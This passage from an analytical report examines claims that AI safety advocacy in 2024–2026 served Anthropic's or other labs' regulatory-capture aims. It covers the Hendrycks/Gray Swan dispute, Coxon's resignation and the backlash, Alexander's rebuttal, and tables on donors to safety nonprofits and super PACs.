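The arrangement deserved attention even though the funding was public, because whoever chooses the advisers has some influence over what legislators hear about, even without giving instructions. But the reports didn't show that Anthropic had chosen a fellow, or that a fellow had drafted a rule to suit it. Two months later, Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Anyone worried about Horizon had at least as much reason to worry about this, because those companies would have to follow whatever rules the senators wrote.

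### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

In July 2024, opponents of SB 1047 said that Dan Hendrycks stood to profit from the bill. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill. He had also co-founded Gray Swan AI, a startup that sells tools to find weaknesses in AI models and protect the models from misuse. The bill's safety protocols and yearly audits could have brought a company like that more business.

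This complaint was fair because, unlike most linkage claims, it was specific about the person, the company and the provisions that might help the company. The possible gain is hard to estimate. The bill covered only a few developers, but they were very rich customers, and other companies might have copied their practices. But the complaint concerned Hendrycks's own interests, and nobody showed that a frontier developer was paying him to support the bill.

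Hendrycks responded that he would give up his shares and stay on as an unpaid adviser. He challenged the billionaire investors who opposed the bill to do the same if their motives were pure, but Andreessen Horowitz kept its AI investments.

Giving up the shares ended his financial interest but couldn't prove that it had never influenced him. His warnings about catastrophic risk are better evidence, because they began before Gray Swan launched. In May 2023 his center published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed it.

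Another Gray Swan co-founder, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, the same month the company came out against SB 1047. Hendrycks advised Musk's xAI for a salary of one dollar. A determined critic could have presented him as an agent of Musk, OpenAI or effective altruism. The field is so small that many of its senior people have some tie to a frontier developer.

### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

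Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and policy chief, described his fears about AI in a speech in Berkeley, which he published as an essay in October 2025. David Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". In Zeff's summary, Sacks was accusing Anthropic of frightening people into passing laws that would help it and burden startups with paperwork.

Sacks's one solid piece of evidence was that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to endorse SB 53. But the law was a poor example of burdening startups with paperwork, because its revenue threshold exempts most of them, as Amodei pointed out a week later. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. A better argument for Sacks would have been that light laws lead to heavier ones. Illinois did add yearly audits in 2026, although OpenAI supported that bill too.

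Zeff had heard Clark's speech in person and thought it sounded genuine. He also doubted that a truly sophisticated strategy would involve making an enemy of the federal government, since Sacks had complained that Anthropic acted as a "foe of the Trump administration". This objection is reasonable but not decisive, because Anthropic was supporting a state law and the administration had no way to stop California from passing it.

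### Coxon's resignation and the call to slow down

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In seven posts he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and racing towards AI that could improve itself. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) reported that the thread had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as an earlier well-known resignation from OpenAI.

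Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company didn't have a plan yet. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Companies seldom agree with a departing employee who says they are endangering everyone, so it isn't surprising that some people thought the whole thing was staged.

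Four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He noted that people had accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture for supporting regulation in the past.

This went well beyond what the company had asked for before. Three months earlier, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic and other safety advocates had mostly pursued modest measures, such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on jobs. He said these weren't enough but had seemed like all that was possible.

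*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman agreed with the September essay within hours, and that Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported its general direction. Support from three of the rivals that Anthropic was supposedly trying to hold back counts against the idea of a plot by one company, but it fits the idea of a cartel, in which the leading companies agree on rules that keep newcomers out.

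In the Associated Press article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News, Garance Burke reported that the two companies saw Coxon's post as a chance to advertise their safety work and present themselves as cautious market leaders just before selling shares to the public. Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Burke's account is plausible, but it doesn't show that the companies arranged the resignation. Burke also noted that the companies' aims may differ from those of Coxon, who had called for a pause in development, although OpenAI said it had discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google.

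### The articles about Coxon and Anthropic's allies

The conservative site Townhall was questioning the resignation within two days. Bolt (2026) wrote in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* that the story had become "a lot more complicated". The following week, the veteran AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) offered a fuller theory in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. He argued that Coxon had belonged to a movement worried about AI catastrophe before he joined either company, and had chosen when to go public with that movement's help. Goertzel accepted that the fear "seems heartfelt".

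If Goertzel is right that Coxon was already alarmed when he arrived at Anthropic, his change of heart is weaker evidence of what goes on inside the company, though he may still have learned a lot there. Many readers must have assumed that he was an ordinary programmer who had seen something there that alarmed him. But Goertzel's theory doesn't support the claim that Anthropic was behind the warnings, because in his version an outside movement targeted the company and placed its message inside it.

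The most specific allegation came on 24 September from Pirate Wires (2026), a news site that covers technology and politics. It cited unnamed sources who said DEY., a public relations firm that represents several prominent safety advocates, was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had said he wasn't working with any outside organization. One source added that the firm had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, another well-known advocate, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

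If the sources are right, Coxon's denial was misleading, and some people outside Anthropic knew what he was going to do. The public has a legitimate interest in knowing this. It would show that safety advocates planned a publicity campaign, as advocates of most causes do, but it would give no reason to think Anthropic paid for it.

Other articles went further and tied the safety groups to Anthropic itself. On 17 September, the Washington Examiner published Hudson Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026), which said that allies of the company were backing organizations that warn about AI. "Allies" could mean Anthropic's staff, its shareholders, or donors who share its views on risk. Only the staff take instructions from the company, but a reader who saw just the headline might conclude that Anthropic was running the groups.

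Two days later the New York Post accused Anthropic of helping to "seed a growing AI panic in Congress". *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) had a better factual basis than most of these accounts because it described the company's own documented gifts to Public First Action. Earle also reported that some lawmakers considered the safety campaign a disguised attempt to freeze out competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told him that companies benefit from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". That can be true of regulation in general. The article showed that Anthropic spends heavily to influence Congress, but this spending is compatible with either concern for safety or a wish to hinder competitors.

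On 21 September, the Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticized METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do. Amodei had used METR's monitoring of Anthropic as a model for outside oversight. The paper described METR as Anthropic's "favored" evaluator. It objected that METR's chief executive had supported open borders and that METR worked with the RAND Corporation, a research organization that gets more than half its money from the federal government. It also compared safety researchers to the experts who had advised social media companies on disinformation.

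None of this shows that METR's tests are unsound. A better question about METR is how independent an evaluator can be when the company it evaluates controls its access. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raised a version of this question without mentioning anyone's politics. Amodei had compared METR's role to that of bank regulators, and Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, replied that bank regulators are effective because the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

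A group that works for Anthropic would also be unlikely to attack it. In November 2026, Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety organized the MisAnthropic Statement, a public condemnation of the company. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the whole safety movement is a front, though it doesn't rule out that some groups are.

### The memo on effective altruism

By mid-September the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism by name. An account belonging to the Pentagon's technology office posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) interpreted the attacks as an attempt to discredit public worry about AI before it could lead to legislation.

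A memo connecting the movement to Anthropic then circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that the author was a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and listed Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who had built its network. The adviser labeled a section on their family and professional ties "The Anthropic knot".

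Some of those ties are close. Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, led Open Philanthropy for years and later joined Anthropic. Dario Amodei was an early signatory of the movement's best-known charitable giving pledge. Anthropic's leaders have still tried to distance themselves from the movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism," and her brother has said in interviews that he isn't a member. Those statements may accurately describe how they see themselves, but they understate how much the company and the movement overlap.

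The memo overstated the case in the other direction. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, started effective altruism in 2009 with a pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. Amodei didn't found or lead the movement. Its members went to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic, as Forlini noted, so their presence at Anthropic doesn't show that the company controls them.

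Much of the memo had little to do with AI. The author accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds. Curi and Caputo pointed out that the memo didn't tie these views directly to Amodei. Even if he held all of them, they wouldn't affect whether a model can help somebody build a weapon.

The memo is better evidence about Trump's allies than about Anthropic. Sources told Curi and Caputo that the president's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety. After serious disputes between Anthropic and the administration earlier in the year, Trump's circle regarded Amodei as the main spokesman for slower AI development, even though Altman, Hassabis and Musk had all called for it that month. Republicans weren't the only ones who disliked effective altruism.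 A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told the reporters that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

### Model Republic's analysis of the backlash

Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, tried to find out who was spreading these claims. He published his results in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston 2026), which appeared on 25 September in Model Republic, an online newsletter. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", connecting AI safety to the "woke left", and criticizing METR, as well as the policy argument that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

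Johnston found that all nine had been around for some time but spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. He thought Amodei's essay probably explained the attention to METR. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to organizations with a stake in the outcome or to people connected with them. He named the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, and the political groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. He concluded that the charge of running a concerted messaging campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

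The analysis is a useful record of who said what and when, and it shows that people with large investments in AI were prominent in the backlash. It is weaker evidence that they coordinated, because a thread with more than 150 million views would produce a spike in posts from almost any group that cares about AI, whether or not its members had spoken to one another. Supporters of regulation presumably posted more that week too.

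The method also limits what the numbers can show. Johnston searched for phrases he already associated with the backlash, so he would have missed critics who used other words, and he can't tell what share of all criticism came from the industry. Software can misread irony, or mistake a post that quotes an attack for one that makes it. Some categories mix smears with legitimate positions, since a person can believe liability law is sufficient without wanting to discredit anyone.

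Johnston offered no proof that anyone had paid for the posts. When an Andreessen Horowitz partner attacks AI safety under his own name, readers can take his job into account. Several of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few critics, such as Jim Stewartson, were on the left and dismissed fears about AI as industry hype. To his credit, Johnston reported these exceptions himself. But he wasn't neutral, because OpenAI had subpoenaed him a year earlier and he runs a group that campaigns against the companies he was writing about.

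### The case for regulatory capture

The best argument against Anthropic is that the rules it wants would help the company, whatever its leaders believe. Like the bootleggers in Yandle's theory, a company can profit from a law that other people support for good reasons. This argument doesn't depend on a secret payment or a publicist.

Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. VandeHei and Allen list mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators who work inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block a training run or a release. Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called this "regulatory capture". He wrote that the requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when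 their product is a single family of models. He also wrote that the requirements wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

The economics behind this are sound. Suppose audits, assessments and resident evaluators cost a company $5 million a year. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 1%. A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 protects small startups from this burden, but it doesn't protect the companies incumbents have most reason to fear, which are those that have just grown large enough to challenge them.

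Custom models are a harder case for both sides. Amodei wrote his principles for frontier developers, so they might not require anything of a business that adapts a small model for its own use. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, particularly ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A law would have to cover small models to address that risk, and that would impose the costs Sacks described.

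Anthropic's position on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, also fits its commercial interests. In July 2026 Nvidia organized a letter against possible American limits on such models. OpenAI and Google added their signatures within days, leaving Anthropic as the only leading developer that hadn't signed. Anthropic said it didn't want a ban, but Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, replied that the company just wanted to ban everything that makes these models good.

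Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, and free models compete with the ones it sells. It would therefore gain from restrictions on such models without being restricted itself. But a company sincerely worried about misuse would probably take the same position, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. It's impossible to tell from the letter which reason mattered more.

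Another part of the argument is that warnings work as advertising. Customers, and perhaps investors, may reason that a model powerful enough to threaten humanity can surely handle office work. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had managed two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. The columnist Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued that the company needed to keep its place in an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue kept accelerating.

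Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction pushes aside present risks, such as military systems that use AI to kill people.

This is a serious case, but several facts fit it badly. Warnings can hurt the company as well as help it, and Curi and Caputo described the political attacks on Amodei as worrying for investors ahead of the share sale. By the end of November Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. A compulsory wait between models would also hurt the leading company most, and could give its rivals time to catch up. The power to block training might have the opposite effect, because if regulators stopped everyone from going beyond today's best models, the companies that already have them would keep their lead.

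Anthropic's conduct over SB 1047 also fits the theory poorly. The company asked for lighter enforcement, which would have helped every developer the bill covered. If it had wanted regulation as a barrier, it should have preferred the strictest version of the bill. Its request could support the complaint that it wants rules it finds acceptable, but that is nearly the opposite of what Sacks alleged.

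### Alexander's reply

In October, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) disputed claims that companies invented the danger to advertise their products, to distract from present harms or to obtain favourable regulation. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, he called all of them clearly false.

His first argument is that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. He also cited Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning with Yann LeCun. LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried.

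Alexander then cited people who gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it. Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic when he did. It is hard to see why either would do this to raise the value of a company he had just left.

A few of the details are weaker than he made them sound. Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023, so he hasn't always been an outsider. Researchers who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer the survey. But that bias would have to be very large to make a fringe opinion look common, and it wouldn't mean that Anthropic's marketing department invented the concern.

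The second argument is about timing. In October 2013 Amodei discussed strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the danger of superintelligent AI, in a conversation whose transcript runs to 62 pages. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed at the time, and Amodei didn't yet work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI companies could be made to cooperate on safety as more of them joined the race. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body.

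Amodei's 2026 call for coordination is recognizably the idea he was discussing nine years earlier, when he had no company to protect. This is strong evidence that he isn't pretending. Altman also wrote publicly, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

Alexander also argues that a plot like this would be incredibly dumb. This is less persuasive, because companies do sometimes run foolish secret campaigns, as Facebook did when it hired Burson-Marsteller to attack Google. The evidence for a plot matters more than whether it would have been clever.

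His reply is a good answer to the claim that companies made up the risk, but a much weaker one to the claim that they are shaping the response to it. The researchers in the survey said that AI might be very dangerous, but they didn't say that a 60-day wait between models was the right precaution or that METR should do the monitoring. Amodei can be sincere and still find it easiest to believe in the remedies that burden Anthropic least. Karpf was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine, but noted that he wasn't concerned enough to delay the share sale. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to reject regulation but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

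The survey also doesn't settle the suspicion about effective altruism. Someone who has never worked for an AI company may still depend on grants from Moskovitz or Tallinn, both of whom invested in Anthropic. AI Impacts, the research group that published the survey, has received money from Open Philanthropy, and Alexander has long been sympathetic to the movement. Shared donors can hardly explain why hundreds of academics worry about extinction, but they could help explain which worried people can afford to lobby for a bill full-time.

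## Who pays the critics?

Foundations and wealthy individuals pay for most of the campaign for AI safety laws. Some of those donors own shares in Anthropic, and the company has given $40 million to one political nonprofit. Musk once funded the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups that OpenAI subpoenaed, but no public record shows him or Meta paying for any of those groups' recent campaigns. There is much better evidence about who funds election committees than about who funds nonprofits, because American law requires the committees to name their donors but lets most nonprofits keep theirs private.

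### What donors have to disclose

Super PACs and candidates' campaigns must tell the Federal Election Commission who gave them money and where each donor works. Donors appear by name once their gifts add up to $200, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Researchers can search for everyone who listed an AI company as their employer, though the forms contain mistakes. One person appeared as an OpenAI employee on $17,500 of donations despite having left for Anthropic in 2024. The search also misses investors, spouses and former staff.

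These reports can arrive after the election they cover. On 2 December 2026, a month after the midterm elections, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) still listed donors to the Public First super PAC only up to 30 September. The next reports were due the following day.

Charities disclose their funding more slowly. One that uses the calendar year files its tax return by mid-May of the next year and can extend the deadline to mid-November, so a gift made in January 2026 may not show up until November 2027, and then only as part of a total. A group that normally takes in $50,000 or less a year files just a short electronic notice.

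Grants are often easier to trace from the donor's records. For example, a direct grant from Musk's foundation to one of these groups would eventually appear in the foundation's return. But if the money first went into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants, the group would appear to have received it from that charity. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, also publish lists of grants. The lists are voluntary, so a group's absence from them doesn't prove that it received nothing from either funder.

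Political nonprofits such as Public First Action and Build American AI, known as 501(c)(4)s after a section of the tax code, disclose the least. They can even give to super PACs without naming their own donors.

### The groups OpenAI and others accused

In this table, "not established" means that the available evidence doesn't settle whether a tie exists, not that somebody looked and found none.

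| Group | Known funders | Tie to Musk | Tie to Meta | Tie to Anthropic | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Heising-Simons Foundation, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Future of Life Institute and others; AI company staff | Denies any; one of its funders once took his money | Denies any, apart from possible gifts by staff | Gifts from staff; Tallinn is an investor | Amounts, dates, individual donors |
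| The Midas Project | Small grants and donations | Denies any | Denies any | Denies any funding | Full donor list |
| Future of Life Institute | Vitalik Buterin, earlier Musk | $10 million pledged in 2015, and later gifts | Not established | Its co-founder Tallinn is an investor | Some individual donors |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Not established | Denies any | Denies any | Not established | Donors |
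| San Francisco Foundation | Many local donors | Denies any | Worked with Zuckerberg's philanthropy on housing | Not established | Names behind many of its funds |
| Ekō | Mostly small donations, by its own account | Not established | Not established | Not established | Individual donors |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Not established | Not established; has criticized him | Not established | Not established | Donors |
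| Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy and others | Its director has advised xAI | Not established | Shares a major donor with Anthropic's early investors | Some individual donors |
| METR | Philanthropic donors, including through the Audacious Project | Not established | Not established | Evaluates its models, without payment by its own account | Some individual donors |

Encode is the most useful case because it has published a list of funders. Its *Donate* page names seven institutional funders, including the Archewell Foundation, set up by Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, and a fund for youth groups that work on technology. The page also says that Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies. Ordinary employees of all the frontier AI companies have donated.

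Encode discloses its main institutional backers, and Ann O'Leary's complaint that OpenAI's critics dodge the question of who funds them is too broad. But the page gives no amounts or dates, so a fund that provided 60% of the budget would look the same as one that provided 2%. The ban also covers executives but not investors, which is why Encode can accept money that comes from Tallinn.

Musk's money is very unlikely to have paid for Encode's work on SB 53 in any meaningful sense. A critic could use the list to link Encode to Musk, since he has funded the Future of Life Institute and the institute has funded Encode. But his $10 million pledge to the institute paid for research grants and came five years before Encode existed. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, later gave the institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million.

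The Midas Project's budget was small enough that it didn't need a billionaire's money. Tyler Johnston once said on Manifund, a website where projects ask for donations, that the group had about $50,000 in the bank and pending grants, which he expected to last about a year. He has also said that the group never spoke to Musk or took his money, and its OpenAI Files report denied any funding or help from OpenAI's competitors.

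The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity is harder to judge. OpenAI's clue about the coalition chair's house was worthless, as The Decoder reported, but that doesn't tell us who the donors are. The coalition and the other groups in that article denied ties to Musk or Meta. Their denials are some evidence, because a group caught lying about this would lose most of its credibility, but a donor list would be stronger.

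The Center for AI Safety received more than $9 million in general support in 2022 and 2023 from Open Philanthropy, which is part of the effective altruist network. But it organized a public statement against Anthropic in November 2026, so it is not a good example of a group that does what Anthropic wants.

METR says it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It has accepted free access to models and computing credits, which it needs for its work. For an evaluator, this dependence probably matters more than a donor's investments, since a developer that dislikes the findings could make the next evaluation harder.

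### Musk's gifts, opinions and advisers

Musk supported the Future of Life Institute for longer than the phrase "early donor" suggests. The European Union's lobbying register still listed his foundation as the institute's main funder in early 2023, even though the institute had received Buterin's gift by then. The institute also listed Musk as an external adviser for a long time. OpenAI therefore had reasonable grounds to ask this group about him, more than it had for any of the others. But his old gifts don't show that he paid for the institute's opposition to OpenAI's restructuring or had any say in it.

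He has also agreed with safety groups in public. In March 2023 he signed the institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. On 26 August 2024 he wrote on X that it was a tough call, but that California should "probably pass" SB 1047. By then the bill had been in the legislature for more than six months and was days from its final votes. His endorsement may have helped the bill slightly, but it is poor evidence that he was behind it.

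The connection through Dan Hendrycks is more direct. xAI named him as an adviser when it launched in July 2023. He was already director of the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm later co-sponsored SB 1047. He took a token salary from xAI and, by his own account, no shares. Journalists still described him as an adviser in 2025, but that doesn't establish whether he is one in December 2026.

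Hendrycks advised Musk's company, xAI, without pay. An unpaid adviser can still want to please a powerful friend, so the bill's supporters should have mentioned the role when they presented him as independent. But the role isn't evidence that Musk funded the center, and the bill would also have applied to xAI.

Musk's known political spending is now going elsewhere. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, cites New York Times reporting that he had given at least $276 million since July to help Republicans in the midterms. A large part went to a super PAC supporting Ken Paxton, the party's Senate candidate in Texas. Someone who spends that much could easily fund a few small nonprofits as well, so the figure doesn't rule out hidden gifts, but it does show that Musk is often willing to influence politics openly.

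### Has any evidence about Meta appeared?

There is evidence that Zuckerberg was willing to discuss Musk's bid for OpenAI, and Meta openly opposed OpenAI's restructuring. But no evidence has emerged that Meta gave money to a group campaigning against OpenAI or for a safety bill.

It would be odd for Meta to fund SB 53's supporters, since it was setting up super PACs to fight state regulation in the same months. Funding groups that only opposed the restructuring would have been less odd, because Meta's interests matched theirs on that issue. That is a reason to ask about Meta's funding, but OpenAI has not published an answer that supports its suspicion.

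Several weak connections would look impressive on a chart. Dustin Moskovitz, the main backer of Coefficient Giving, made his fortune from Facebook but left in 2008. In 2019 the San Francisco Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic company of Zuckerberg and his wife, helped launch a partnership to pay for affordable housing in the Bay Area. Neither connection involves AI legislation. They resemble the grants that Facebook's consultants once used to link George Soros to Freedom from Facebook.

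### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic is the only rival shown to have paid for political advocacy on AI safety. It gave Public First Action $20 million on 12 February 2026 and another $20 million on 21 July, so articles from the first half of the year give the total as $20 million rather than $40 million.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the first gift, it said that opponents of safeguards had vast resources while the other side had few organized efforts. It listed the policies that Public First Action would promote, including transparency rules, export controls on AI chips, and opposition to preemption unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. The company denied that these policies were for its own benefit and said transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models.

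By July its agenda was more ambitious. When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) wrote that transparency alone was no longer enough and that governments should ultimately be able to slow or block the release of dangerous models.

Anthropic was therefore paying a group to promote policies the company also wanted, and it announced the payments itself. There is no public evidence that Anthropic gives the group orders. But a donor of this size has influence even without giving orders, because the group will want a third gift.

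Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported on 30 June that Public First Action had raised over $80 million and that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million. Anthropic had therefore provided at most a quarter of the money by then. A later second gift raised its share to at most 40%.

Citation Needed, a website that tracks technology companies' political spending, describes the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic. Anthropic is the largest publicly named donor, but others, whom Public First Action doesn't name, had given more than $60 million by the end of June. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, said these donors include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X. They could also include Anthropic's own executives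 and shareholders, which would raise the share of the money connected with the company, but nobody outside Public First Action can calculate that share.

Both of Anthropic's gifts came on the condition that the money not be used to influence any candidate's election. This makes some reporting misleading. The headline of Fortune's *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (2026) said that Anthropic spent $10 million to rescue Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. If the network kept to the condition, the money for his election came from other donors.

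Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* used the same reasoning to find a different problem. Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs. Anthropic's money could not be used for this, so the sum must have come from other donors, and voters had no way to learn who they were. Leading the Future's main super PAC does name its donors. Transformer's main donor is Coefficient Giving, so a publication with effective altruist funding was criticizing a group on its own side.

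The condition also matters less than it appears to. Suppose a group has $20 million that it may spend only on education and $20 million that it may spend on anything. It can pay for staff, polling and issue advertising with the restricted money and save all of the unrestricted money for elections. Without the restricted money, it would have to spend some of the other $20 million on those costs. Anthropic can truthfully say that it didn't pay for Bores's advertisements, but its gift probably freed other donors' money for them.

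### Gifts from Anthropic's chief executive and staff

The filings are much clearer about individuals. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May 2026, and five Anthropic employees gave about $2.15 million, including $999,900 from Peter Lofgren, a researcher. Amodei and the five employees together provided 64% of the $4.91 million the committee had raised by the end of September.

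Most of the rest came from Public First Action, which gave $1 million, and from Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000. Cohen told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending and that Leading the Future in particular had motivated him. Kate Woolverton, a Google DeepMind engineer, gave $250,000.

People from Anthropic fund most of this super PAC, but the other committees that support AI regulation have different donors.

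| Committee | Money on record | Main named donors | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action (nonprofit) | Over $80 million by June 2026, then $20 million more from Anthropic | Anthropic | Nearly all other donors |
| Public First (super PAC) | $4.91 million by 30 September 2026 | Amodei and five Anthropic employees | Who supplied Public First Action's $1 million |
| Guardrails Alliance (super PAC and nonprofit) | $11.7 million by October 2026 | AI company staff, two education unions | Donors to its nonprofit |
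| Dream NYC (super PAC) | At least $990,000 from two donors by June 2026 | Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street | Donors of small sums |
| AnthroPAC | $119,019 by spring 2026 | Anthropic staff | Donors of small sums |

The filings for Dream NYC, which supported Bores, show how quickly these shares change. Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic researcher, was at first its only donor, giving $50,000. By the end of March he had given $290,000 of its $402,510, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, put his total at $790,000 by June. Gage lists another committee on the same side, You Can Push Back, which Ripple co-founder Chris Larsen funds with money from cryptocurrency.

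Anthropic's staff also give directly to candidates, up to $7,000 per candidate for a primary and general election combined. By the end of March, filings listed 302 such donations worth more than $880,000, an average of over $12,500 per donor. OpenAI employees had made 162 donations worth over $300,000. Bores and Scott Wiener, who was running for Congress, received the most from Anthropic's employees.

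The company says that employees make these gifts as private citizens. AnthroPAC, its political action committee, is a more official channel. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) explains that employees fund it voluntarily and can each give up to $5,000 a year. Many large companies have a similar committee. Not everyone at Anthropic has the same politics. Shultz reported that co-founder Tom Brown has recently started donating to Republican causes.

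An executive's gift is best treated as a sign of what the company's leadership wants, and an ordinary employee's gift as that person's own unless there is evidence that the company organized it. By that standard, Amodei's $1 million is good evidence of what Anthropic's leadership wants, as Greg Brockman's millions to Leading the Future are for OpenAI. This is fairer than counting all the money as Anthropic's, since the same rule would make Brockman's gifts OpenAI's, which the company denies.

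### OpenAI employees who fund the other side

Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a committee founded partly to oppose the network that OpenAI's president funds. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reported that $200,000 of this came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer. Three others, Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe, gave $5,000 each. Cerón Uribe also gave $200,000 to Dream NYC and $28,000 to candidates.

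He told WIRED that he had spent four years researching ways to reduce harm from AI and feared the research would go to waste without rules to hold companies accountable. OpenAI staff also gave directly to candidates. By June, 16 employees had given $86,000 to Bores and 17 had given $93,000 to Wiener. OpenAI had opposed Wiener's bill, SB 1047.

The theory that people support regulation to help Anthropic does not easily explain these gifts. OpenAI employees usually own shares in OpenAI, so a law that favoured Anthropic at OpenAI's expense would cost them money. Yet some of them are funding the same candidates as Anthropic's staff. The most likely explanation is that people at both companies worry about the technology.

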